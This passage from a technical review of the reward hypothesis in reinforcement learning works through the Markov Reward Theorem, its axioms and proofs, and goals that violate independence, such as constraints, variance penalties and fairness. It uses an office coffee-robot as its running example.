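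The axiom is easier to picture when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin decides which of two histories happens, and t comes before one of them. The agent must be indifferent to which history t comes before, even if one is much better and t delays it.

### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem says that a preference relation satisfies the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if it has a utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

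u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The reward r is unique up to its unit. The discount function is the γ in the axiom, and it is unique too unless the agent is indifferent between all histories.

The proof is short. The vNM theorem provides a utility function, and we can choose its zero so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the transition on its own. Now put A = h and B = ε in the fifth axiom, with the same p:

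p(t·h) + (1 − p)ε ~ p(t·ε) + (1 − p)h.

Equally good lotteries have equal expected utility. Taking expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) is 0 and u(t) is r(t), this is the formula in the theorem.

Applying the formula again to h, and so on to the end of the history, gives the discounted total of Assumption 3. A policy's expected utility and expected total after n steps are therefore equal for every n. Assumptions 2 and 3 then rank policies the same way, as Assumption 4 requires.

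For the converse, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Equating this difference for two histories and rearranging gives the fifth axiom for single histories. The proof that Bowling and colleagues published in the 2023 conference proceedings stops there, although the axiom covers lotteries. The missing step is easy because the utility of a lottery is an average, and the same equation holds for averages. The proceedings also present the formula for u(t·h) as a definition, although it is the result to prove.

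No proof can determine whether the four assumptions capture what Sutton meant, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". It uses the five axioms to distinguish the goals that reward can express from the open-ended process of evolution.

### Building the reward from choices

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and discount factors from a person's preferences. It uses only the empty history, each transition on its own, and each transition repeated once. It sorts these histories from worst to best, then finds, for each of the others, the gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. These gambles give the histories' utilities, which the algorithm shifts so that the empty history has utility 0.

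By the theorem, u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). The reward is therefore u(t), and the discount factor is

γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1.

Suppose there are two transitions, a and b, and the person's choices give the following utilities.

| Transition | Utility once | Utility twice | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 3 | 5.7 | 3 | 0.9 |

These numbers determine the utility of every other history. For example, u(ab) = 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and u(ba) = 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. The person has not yet made any choice involving ab, so we can test the prediction that they will find ab exactly as good as a gamble with a 2.5/5.7, or 44%, chance of bb and otherwise nothing. If they don't, their preferences violate the fifth axiom. The algorithm doesn't check this because it assumes that the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

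For the coffee robot, the algorithm needs only five histories, but its estimates of the discount factors are sensitive to small errors in the person's answers. On a scale from nothing to bb, the break-even chance is 17.5% for a and 26.3% for aa. If the person answers 18% for a instead, the estimate of γ(a) drops from 0.5 to 0.46.

The formula for the discount factor fails when u(t) = 0, because it then divides zero by zero. This happens with the coffee robot. A wait is worth nothing, and so are two waits, although a wait reduces the value of a later cup. Another continuation is needed, and any history h with a utility other than 0 will do:

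γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h).

If h is a delivery, the discount factor for a wait is (0.8 − 0)/1 = 0.8. We can always choose a single transition as h, because if every transition had a reward of 0, every history would have a utility of 0 and the discount factors would make no difference.

The printed procedure for finding break-even points also contains an error. When a history is better than the gamble, the procedure raises the chance of the worst outcome, which makes the gamble even worse. Ordinary bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the break-even point, works. A later revision of the paper, but not the proceedings version, links to a Python implementation of the algorithm.

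### Why the empty history fixes the zero of reward

For the endless streams that Meyer and Epstein studied, one could add a constant to every utility, which could even reverse the order of the rewards. Here, the condition u(ε) = 0 rules this out. A transition's reward is positive if the transition alone is better than nothing, and negative if it is worse.

Choices between policies may never reveal this zero. Suppose γ is 0.9 everywhere. One designer gives the robot 1 for a delivery and 0 for a wait, and another gives it 0 for a delivery and −1 for a wait. After n steps, the second total is lower than the first by 1 + 0.9 + ⋯ + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, whatever the robot has done. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way and differ only in how they compare histories of different lengths. The first designer prefers one delivery to an empty history, while the second is indifferent between them.

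When discount factors vary, the choice of zero point for rewards also affects which policy is better. With the rewards and factors in the table above, repeating a forever totals 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and repeating b forever totals 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If we subtract 5 from both rewards, the totals become −4/0.5 = −8 and −2/0.1 = −20, so repeating a is now better. A designer who uses variable discount factors therefore has to decide how each transition compares with nothing happening.

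### What one discount factor for every transition requires

Most practical systems use a constant discount factor. The five axioms imply this only if the γ in the fifth axiom is the same for every transition. Shakerinava and colleagues state the axiom with a single γ between 0 and 1 and derive the constant discount from it.

One can also test for a constant factor without knowing its value. Given the five axioms, the factor is constant exactly when, for all transitions s and t and all lotteries A and B,

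½(t·A) + ½(s·B) ~ ½(t·B) + ½(s·A).

A coin decides between two transitions, each with its own continuation, and it must not matter which continuation goes with which transition. Bowling and colleagues prove that this holds when every factor is 1, and the same argument works for any shared factor. In the other direction, the difference in expected utility between the two sides is

½ × [γ(t) − γ(s)] × [u(A) − u(B)],

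which is always 0 only if the factors are equal or every history is equally good.

The preferences over a and b fail this test. A coin toss between ab and b alone is worth (2.5 + 3)/2 = 2.75, while a toss between a alone and bb is worth (1 + 5.7)/2 = 3.35. Both tosses give the same chances of starting with a or b, and the same chance that another b follows. The person prefers the second toss because an extra b is worth 2.7 after b but only 1.5 after a.

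Episodic tasks do not strictly have a constant discount factor either, because the factor changes, for example from 0.9 during an episode to 0 at the end.

Bowling and colleagues do not discuss hyperbolic discounting, but it violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a cup is worth 1 immediately, 1/2 after one wait and 1/3 after two. Putting a wait before an immediate cup multiplies its value by 1/2, and putting another wait before that multiplies the value by 2/3. The axiom allows only one factor for a wait, so no reward that depends only on the latest transition fits these preferences, even with variable discount factors.

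### The relation to memorylessness

Temporal γ-indifference specifies how much a transition shrinks every difference in value, so it looks suspiciously close to the theorem's conclusion. Memorylessness, the axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, is almost equivalent, even though it requires only that putting the same transition in front of two lotteries never change which one is preferred.

Bowling and colleagues state that, if γ can be any nonnegative number, the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference are together equivalent to the vNM axioms and memorylessness. But their proof assumes that γ is positive, and the statement is false if γ can be 0. If γ(t) = 0, everything that follows t is equally good. Memorylessness would then require everything to be equally good even when t does not come first.

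The revised axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues restores the equivalence with an added clause for terminal events, after which the agent is indifferent to what happens.

| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Possible discount factors |
|---|---|
| Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Memorylessness with a clause for terminal events | 0 or any positive number |
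| Additivity | Only 1 |

Temporal γ-indifference, as stated with γ between 0 and 1, and memorylessness are separate conditions, and neither implies the other. Two examples show this: an episode that ends with a factor of 0 satisfies temporal γ-indifference but not memorylessness, and the reverse is true of the risk-averse person whose losses have a multiplier of 2.

The proof that memorylessness gives a fixed factor also has a small gap. It compares every history with a best one and a worst one, but there are infinitely many finite histories, so there may be no best or worst one. Using any two histories of unequal value as reference points instead closes the gap, as it does for the vNM theorem.

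The equivalence makes the fifth axiom easier to evaluate. Someone who accepts the vNM axioms and thinks the past should not affect the ranking of possible futures must also accept a fixed positive factor for each transition. The upper limit of 1 on this factor needs a separate defence. Meyer and Epstein derived it from bounded utility over endless streams, but Bowling and colleagues rank only finite histories and include the limit in the axiom.

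### Two counterexamples to Markov reward

Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some sets of acceptable policies have no Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues take two of Abel's counterexamples and identify what each violates.

In the *steady-state* counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states and one action keeps it there. Suppose the robot stays on the first floor under two policies that differ only in what it would do on the second floor, and the designer accepts one policy and rejects the other. No reward function can distinguish them, because the robot receives the same reward under both.

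This violates Assumption 2. The two policies produce identical lotteries over histories, so a goal that ranks lotteries must rank the policies equally. The designer may have a good reason to care about the second floor, such as the chance that someone carries the robot upstairs. But then the second floor is reachable, so the two policies produce different lotteries and a reward may be able to separate them.

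The *entailment* counterexample has the same structure as wanting coffee on exactly one floor. The robot alternates between two floors, and the acceptable policies deliver on one floor and wait on the other. Write d₁ and w₁ for a delivery and a wait on the first floor, and d₂ and w₂ for the same on the second. The natural preferences over two-step histories are

d₁w₂ ≻ d₁d₂ and w₁d₂ ≻ w₁w₂.

These preferences satisfy Assumption 2 but violate the fifth axiom. The first comparison requires γ(d₁) × [u(w₂) − u(d₂)] to be positive, so w₂ must be better than d₂ on its own. The second requires γ(w₁) × [u(d₂) − u(w₂)] to be positive, so d₂ must be better than w₂, which is a contradiction. Bowling and colleagues mention only one first transition in their argument, but the contradiction requires both, because the first comparison alone just means that waiting is better than delivering on the second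 floor.

Someone who insists on the steady-state preference has to reject the idea that goals concern what happens. The entailment preference is compatible with that idea, since the vNM axioms still provide a utility function, but the reward for the second floor has to depend on what the robot did on the first.

### Policies that remain unranked

Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries over finite histories. The agent may still be unable to compare two policies, because Assumption 2 is a form of the overtaking criterion.

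Suppose a delivery has a reward of 1, a wait has a reward of 0, and every discount factor is 1. The utility of a history is then the number of deliveries in it, and this utility satisfies all five axioms. Policy P delivers on steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, while policy Q delivers on all the other steps.

| Deliveries after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
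| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

P moves ahead on steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and Q moves ahead on steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. Neither total stays at least as large as the other from any step onward, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. Average overtaking would rank them equally, because the average lead is 0.

Such cases cannot arise if the policies have different average rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that they also cannot arise if the averages are equal but the remainder, which is a policy's total reward minus its average times the number of steps, converges to a different limit for each policy. A policy that earns one extra cup on the first day and then matches another is therefore better. P and Q both average half a cup per step, but their remainders keep moving between −0.5 and 0.5, so they never converge.

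This does not contradict the theorem, because the reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does, and both leave P and Q unranked. But it shows that a Markov reward can represent an incomplete ranking of policies. An informal restatement by Abel and Ho, which applies the five axioms to preferences over policies, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Comparing running totals also differs slightly from the usual discounted criterion. With γ = 0.9, suppose one policy earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns 0.1 on every step. Both have a discounted return of 1, so the usual criterion ranks them equally. But after n steps the second policy's running total is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is always below the first policy's total of 1, so Assumption 3 makes the first policy strictly better.

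Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their four assumptions, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms hold. Only the "if" part follows from the theorem, because Assumption 2 compares histories only when they have the same length. A designer could rank histories of equal length by their expected number of deliveries and refuse to compare histories of different lengths. This would violate completeness, yet a reward of 1 per delivery would rank policies exactly as the designer does. The axioms are necessary for a reward to represent every comparison between lotteries, but choosing a policy doesn't require all of those comparisons.

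### Goals held by a designer

So far, the theorem covers subjective goals, which the agent holds over its own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues extend it to objective goals by replacing the agent's histories with the designer's, which may or may not include the agent's actions. If the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward and a discount factor for each of the designer's observations.

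The designer still has to pass these numbers to the agent. One way is to send the reward and the discount factor separately. Bowling and colleagues instead have the designer send a single number that is already discounted, because standard agents receive only a reward. On step i, the agent receives

γ(o₁) × γ(o₂) × ⋯ × γ(oᵢ₋₁) × r(oᵢ),

where o₁, o₂, … are the designer's observations, and it maximizes the plain sum.

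This keeps the standard interface, but the reward the agent receives no longer depends only on the latest transition. If each wait has a factor of 0.8, the robot receives 1 for delivering at once, 0.8 after one wait and 0.64 after two. To calculate this, the designer only needs to keep track of the product of the factors so far. But an agent that doesn't know the product will see the same delivery earn different rewards, which makes the reward harder to predict.

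The printed version of the assumption for designers contains an error. Under it, one policy is at least as good as another only if its total is eventually strictly larger, so no policy would be at least as good as itself. The theorem clearly requires the earlier wording, "at least as large".

The designer's observations can also include records that the agent's observations lack. For the colleague who finds a second cup a nuisance, the designer could record a first cup and a later cup as different observations and give them different rewards. This raises a new difficulty because the fifth axiom covers every sequence of observations, including impossible ones in which a later cup comes before any first cup. Bowling and colleagues suggest a weaker version that applies only to sequences that the environment and the designer's records can produce together, but they do not state or prove a theorem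 for it.

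## 2020 to 2026: Goals that violate independence

A goal that violates independence has no utility function over histories, so we cannot define its reward as a change in utility. Even a reward that depends on the whole past cannot express all of the goal's comparisons between lotteries. Some of these goals are common in engineering, and others have serious moral arguments behind them.

### Constraints on averages

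Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, observed that real problems are often easiest to specify with several objectives. A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. The agent maximizes the expected total of one, and the others restrict which policies it may use.

Suppose r₁ is the number of cups the office robot delivers and r₂ is the change in its battery charge. The goal is to maximize E[r₁] subject to E[r₂] ≥ 0. We write (10, −1) for a history with ten cups and a loss of one unit of charge. Any lottery that meets the constraint is better than any that breaks it.

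Doing nothing, (0, 0), is therefore better than (10, −1). We now mix each of them 50/50 with (0, 2), a history in which the robot only recharges.

| Option | On its own | Mixed half-and-half with (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Meets the constraint | (0, 1), meets the constraint |
| (10, −1) | Breaks the constraint | (5, 0.5), meets the constraint |

Both mixtures meet the constraint and the second delivers more coffee, so the order reverses, which violates independence. The preferences also violate continuity, which requires some mixture of (2, 0) and (10, −1) to be exactly as good as (1, 0), because (2, 0) is better than (1, 0) and (10, −1) is worse. No such mixture exists, since any chance of (10, −1) breaks the constraint and makes the mixture worse than (1, 0), while (2, 0) for certain is better. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples, but their constraint has to allow a particular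 history in the first example and forbid it in the second.

Maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards, r₁ + λr₂, can fail to single out the best policy, whatever the weight λ. Suppose the robot can choose only between (10, −1) and (0, 2). Its best policy under the constraint is to choose the first with probability 2/3, which delivers 6.67 cups on average and leaves the expected charge unchanged. If λ is below 10/3, always delivering maximizes the sum, and if λ is above 10/3, always recharging does. At exactly 10/3 all policies tie, including those that break the constraint.

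*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a larger class of goals that includes this one. These goals are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a fixed Markov reward cannot express them. The paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. In the battery example, the second player raises the reward per unit of charge when the robot loses charge and lowers it when the robot gains charge. This reward hovers around 10/3, and the robot delivers about two-thirds of the time. Because the reward keeps changing as part of the training method, it is not a fixed description of the goal.

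### Penalties for variance

Investors often score a gamble by its mean minus a penalty for its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the score is the mean minus three times the variance. A guaranteed return of 1 scores 1, and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

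This violates independence. Since 1 is better than 0, independence requires a half-and-half mixture of 1 and 0 to be better than a half-and-half mixture of 0 and 0. But the first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is a certain 0, which scores higher. Continuity holds because the score changes smoothly with the probabilities. Oddly, the penalty also leads to rejecting a coin toss that can never turn out worse than the certain 0.

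Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The best action therefore depends on the past. They attribute this to the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and suggest adding the first reward to the state.

That diagnosis misses the main problem. Putting the same past in front of two lotteries adds the same amount to every total, which shifts both means equally and does not change the variances. The ranking therefore stays the same, so these preferences are memoryless. If they also satisfied independence, the fifth axiom would follow, except for its upper limit of 1 on the discount factor. The axiom fails here because it compares mixtures, and the score does not rank mixtures the way independence requires.

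The table scores the agent's four deterministic plans under two penalties.

| Added after a 0 | Added after a 1 | Possible totals | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 2 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the penalty is 1 and the first reward was 1. Adding another 1 is better if the agent would have added 1 after a first reward of 0 (1.25 against 1), and worse if it would have added 0 (0 against 0.25). The right choice therefore depends on what the agent would have done after a reward it didn't receive. A history contains only what happened, so adding it to the state cannot produce a reward function that ranks all four plans correctly.

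Under a penalty of 3, the suggested remedy ranks these four plans correctly if, for example, it gives a reward of 2 for adding 1 after a 0 and a reward of 1 for adding 0 after a 1. But it fails for plans that involve a coin toss. An agent that always adds 1 after a 0 and tosses a coin after a 1 scores 0.69, which is below both of the plans it mixes. An expected reward would put it between them.

Recording the total is more useful for finding the best plan. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so one can choose a target m and maximize the expected value of

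total − penalty × (total − m)².

For a fixed m, this is an ordinary expected utility, and setting m to the mean of the best plan makes that plan optimal. But the right m depends on the environment. Under a penalty of 1, the best plan has a mean of 1.5. If the agent could not add anything after a first reward of 0, the right m would drop to 0.5, and the best response to a first reward of 1 would change from adding 1 to adding 0.

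### Fairness

In 1967 Peter Diamond, who had proved the impossibility theorem for endless streams two years earlier, objected to independence on grounds of fairness. Suppose the robot has one cup left, and two colleagues, Ann and Ben, want it equally. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, but many people would say that tossing a coin is better than either, because it gives both a chance.

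Independence rules this out. If we mix each outcome half-and-half with "Ben gets the cup", one mixture is the coin toss and the other gives Ben the cup for certain, so the coin toss and giving Ben the cup must be equally good. More generally, the coin toss's expected utility is an average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't exceed the larger one, so no utility function over who gets the cup can make the coin toss strictly best.

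Diamond was answering John Harsanyi, who had used expected utility theory to argue that society should maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. Diamond accepted independence for one person's choices but not for society's, because it may matter how a society distributes chances as well as how it distributes goods.

### Keeping to a plan

One argument for independence uses the covered coin, which has landed but not yet been seen. A related argument is that an agent who violates independence will abandon its own plans.

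Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot recharges, (0, 2), or gets to choose between doing nothing, (0, 0), and delivering, (10, −1). Before the toss, planning to deliver gives (5, 0.5) and planning to do nothing gives (0, 1), so the robot plans to deliver. If the toss then gives it the choice and it applies its goal only to the options that remain, it does nothing, because delivering breaks the constraint. The robot has then followed the plan it ranked lower before the toss, and by that ranking it would have done better to commit to delivering.

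As Shakerinava and colleagues mention, a constrained process may have no single stationary policy that is best from every starting state. In the same example, delivering is best for a robot that starts before the toss, but doing nothing is best for one that starts at the choice.

The other two goals can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. An agent with a variance penalty of 3 plans to add 0 after a first reward of 1. But once it has received the 1, that reward is no longer uncertain, and adding another 1 looks better. If the coin gives Ann the cup, someone who applies Diamond's preference afresh would rather toss again than hand it over. The same would be true after every toss, so they would never hand over the cup.

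Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this argument assumes the agent ignores the risks it has already run. Someone who violates independence cares about how the possible outcomes relate to one another, and has no reason to ignore those that did not happen. In his example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets the only treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses because he has had his chance, so she keeps to her plan even though she violates independence.

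Machina's solution requires the agent to remember both what has happened and what could have happened, as in the table of plans above. The standard planning algorithms work backward from the last step and value each state by what can still follow, so they cannot use this information.

His reply is more convincing for some goals than for others. The child did have a chance, which is a good reason not to toss again. The robot's case is less clear. If the constraint covers a large fleet, other robots recharge while this one delivers, and their charge makes up for its loss. But if there is only one robot and one toss, the charge it might have gained doesn't help it.

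Independence can also be defended by describing outcomes in more detail. "Ann gets the cup after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the cup because the robot chose her" can count as different outcomes. Someone who values the first more can prefer the coin toss without violating independence. In reinforcement learning, the designer would record the toss as a transition and give a higher reward for a delivery that follows a toss.

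This works for fairness because a toss is an event that the history can include. Variance and constraints on averages depend on the probabilities themselves, so each outcome would have to describe the whole lottery that produced it. Mixing two lotteries would then change their outcomes, so independence would no longer rule out any preference.

### A weaker condition that guarantees a best policy

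Designers often need a best policy more than a reward. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study when such a policy exists. They want a theory of learning from human comparisons, which developers use to train language models. Existing guarantees for this method assume that the comparisons reflect some reward.

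They replace independence with *consistency*, which keeps only one direction of it. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third lottery must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse the preference.

One of their examples involves an unacceptable risk. Suppose any lottery with a chance of scalding someone is worse than any lottery without one, and lotteries that carry this risk are ranked only by its size. Delivering a cup safely is better than delivering nothing, but if we add a 1% chance of scalding to both, they become equally bad. These preferences violate independence but satisfy consistency, and no reward can express them.

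Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if a ranking is complete, transitive and consistent, and the task has a fixed finite length, then some deterministic policy is best from every history that can arise, even if the environment depends on the whole past. They work backward from the last step, choosing the best action after each history. Consistency ensures that improving some parts of a mixture never makes the whole mixture worse, so they can keep these choices fixed as they move back. It also ensures that randomizing over actions is never better than taking the best one.

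Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that one policy is best at every time. In one counterexample, an action is good if a particular first step was bound to happen and bad otherwise. While that step is still uncertain, the best plan avoids the action. Once the step has happened, the best plan takes the action, so no policy is best at both times.

The three goals above violate even consistency. The battery constraint and the variance penalty reverse strict preferences, and Diamond's coin toss turns a tie into a strict preference. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and in the examples above no policy is best at every stage. The theorem does cover goals that put safety first and use other criteria only to break ties. These goals satisfy independence but not continuity.

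### Goals about the whole distribution of returns

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, consider goals that score the entire probability distribution of an agent's return. They extend the state with a "stock", a running total of past rewards whose starting value the designer can choose.

Suppose the robot should deliver exactly three cups. The stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each cup, and the robot maximizes the expected value of −|final stock|. The reward for each step is the change in this utility, so the first three cups earn 1 each and any further cup earns −1. If the stock starts at −2 instead, the same robot's goal is to deliver two cups. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent reached different target scores in this way. Abel and Ho mention the related goal of keeping a total within a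 range, where the utility can be minus the distance from the range.

These goals satisfy independence because each is an expected utility of the total. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, even with the stock in the state, no reward can reproduce an objective that is not an expected utility. The variance penalty is one such objective, so it cannot be fully expressed as a reward even with a larger state.

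Their own method does not need a reward. It stores the whole distribution of future returns for each state and stock, and works backward, choosing the action whose distribution scores best. If the task is finite and undiscounted, this works for every environment exactly when the objective satisfies a condition they call indifference to mixtures. The condition requires that if one policy's returns are at least as good as another's from every starting point, they are still at least as good when the starting point is random. This is essentially the same as consistency. One rule that satisfies it treats every chance of a negative return, however small, as equally unacceptable. No utility function represents this rule, but the method can optimize it.

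For endless discounted tasks, their guarantees also require that small changes to a distribution make only small changes to its score. They prove that only expected utilities satisfy both conditions. Whether the method can handle any other objective in such tasks is an open question.

Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of risk, is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. It violates the mixture condition.

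| Option | Average of the worst half | After mixing half-and-half with a certain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of −1 or 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The order flips, so this measure violates independence. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced a method in 2011 that can still maximize it. For a suitable target, the problem becomes minimizing the expected shortfall below that target, which is an expected-utility problem. The agent needs to remember only the target and its running total, far less than Machina's solution requires in general. As with the variance penalty, the right target depends on the available policies, so no single reward expresses the goal in every environment.

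### Independence for chance but not for choice

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms deliberately violate independence. They use a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β favors better actions more strongly. They also add an entropy bonus to the value of each state. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so the bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly. Independence rules out this bonus because it requires a lottery's value to equal the average value of its parts.

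In July 2026, Pitis proposed a way to reconcile the two in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. He applies the vNM axioms only to deterministic plans, so that all the randomness comes from the environment. Together with dynamic consistency, this gives the same rewards and variable discount factors as his 2019 theorem. He assumes that they still apply when the agent faces further choices after a step, and adds axioms for the agent's own random choices:

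- *Policy IIA* (independence of irrelevant alternatives) means that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- *Value IIA* means that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action.
- *Monotonicity* means that better actions are more likely, and that improving an action never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

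With at least three actions, Pitis proves that these axioms hold if and only if the agent uses a softmax policy and the value of a state is

V = (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(βQ) over all actions.

This equals the average value of the actions plus 1/β times the entropy.

For example, suppose delivering is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and β = 1. The robot delivers with probability 0.73. If the environment chose with the same probabilities, the result would be worth 0.73, but when the robot chooses, it is worth 1.31. The difference of 0.58 is the entropy bonus. Removing the option to wait would lower the value by 0.31, to 1, and removing the option to deliver would lower it by 1.31, to 0. Each action's probability is 1 − exp(−loss), where the loss is the drop in value from removing that action. This gives 0.27 for waiting and 0.73 for delivering.

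The proof first derives the softmax policy from Policy IIA. With three actions, the ratio of the first probability to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. The function that turns value differences into probability ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and because it is also monotonic, it must be exponential. The proof then derives the bonus from Value IIA. The final value of a set of three actions must be the same whatever order they are added in, which is possible only if adding an action that ends up with probability p raises the value by −log(1 − p)/β.

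Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption". Without it, an agent could follow a softmax policy while the value of a state was simply the average value of its actions, weighted by their probabilities. Value IIA rules this out because it requires an action's probability to be a function of the value lost when that action is removed. Under averaging, removing one of four equally good actions loses no value, and neither does removing one of five, but the removed action's probability is 1/4 in the first case and 1/5 in the second. Pitis shows that, given his other assumptions, the axiom is equivalent to assuming that a state's value is this average minus a separate term for each action's probability, which comes close to assuming an entropy bonus from the start. He acknowledges that his axioms do not explain why choice is valuable.

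The axioms give poor results when actions are near-duplicates. Giving the robot a second, identical way to deliver would raise the value of delivering by 0.69 at β = 1, even though the robot could do nothing new. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and a softmax policy gives those ten a combined 91% of the probability. He suggests grouping similar actions and applying the axioms within each group.

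The theorem also does not show that an agent should act randomly. An agent that always takes the best action gives probability 0 to every worse action, even if some are much worse than others. Monotonicity rules out such an agent by requiring the less bad actions to be more likely.

A softmax policy occasionally takes even very bad actions, which can be a problem if discount factors exceed 1. In one of Pitis's examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always taking the safe action has a value of 20. But if the policy's inverse temperature β is below about 0.38, the agent takes the risky action so often that the equation for its value has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes such cases.

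Pitis's distinction does not help with variance penalties or constraints on averages, because those goals violate independence even when all the randomness comes from the environment. It does not capture Diamond's idea of fairness either, because the entropy bonus is the same whether the robot is choosing between two people or two identical mugs, and the robot gets no bonus if someone else tosses the coin.

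## 2022 to 2026: Goals that depend on the past

A goal can satisfy all four vNM axioms and still not be expressible as a Markov reward. Suppose the colleague's first coffee is worth 1, later coffees are worth nothing, and each biscuit is worth 3. The utility of a history is the sum of these values, and lotteries over histories are ranked by expected utility.

A Markov reward would have to satisfy the formula of Bowling and colleagues, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). One coffee has utility 1, so r(c) = 1. Two coffees also have utility 1, so γ(c) must be 0. Then cb would have utility 1 too, but its utility is 4, which requires γ(c) = 1.

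These preferences are not memoryless either. A coffee is better than nothing at first, but after one coffee, a second is only as good as nothing. A coffee is also not a terminal event, because biscuits still matter after it.

We can solve the problem by including in the state a flag that records whether the colleague has had coffee. A coffee earns 1 if the flag is off and 0 if it is on, a biscuit always earns 3, and every discount factor is 1. Then cc earns 1 and cb earns 4. The fifth axiom also covers impossible sequences, but we can score each of them by adding up its rewards, and the extended ranking satisfies all five axioms.

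*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2022) constructs a state in a similar way to resolve the entailment counterexample, in which the colleagues want coffee on exactly one floor.

### Finite automata as memory

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) also uses a coffee example, in which an agent is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. An agent that treats this reward as Markov will perform poorly. The paper's algorithms learn a finite automaton, a machine that has finitely many states and updates its state after each step. The coffee flag is an automaton with two states.

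If the reward depends on the past only through an automaton's state, it is Markov in the combined state of the environment and the automaton. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) applies this to an agent that sees only an image of a grid. The image shows whether the agent is on an item now, but not which items it has already visited, so the automaton has to track those.

Designers who can write the goal as a logical formula can compute the memory from it. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) constructs the smallest equivalent decision process for goals in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The reward arrives only when the whole sequence satisfies the formula, so the paper suggests rewarding partial progress as well. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not require a formula and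 instead uses integer programming to infer from data which hidden events change later rewards.

### Combining objectives with different discount factors

A reward may have to depend on the past even when it combines goals that each have a Markov reward. Suppose the robot works for Ann, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Ben, whose discount factor is 0.9, and it adds up their values with equal weight. One step from now, it can do either something worth 10 to Ann or something worth 6 to Ben. Discounted to now, these are worth 5 and 5.4, so the robot plans to help Ben. At that step, they are worth 10 and 6, so it helps Ann.

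Pitis gives a more damaging example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

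The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids the problem. As in his 2019 paper, he ranks prospects rather than histories. His axioms are:

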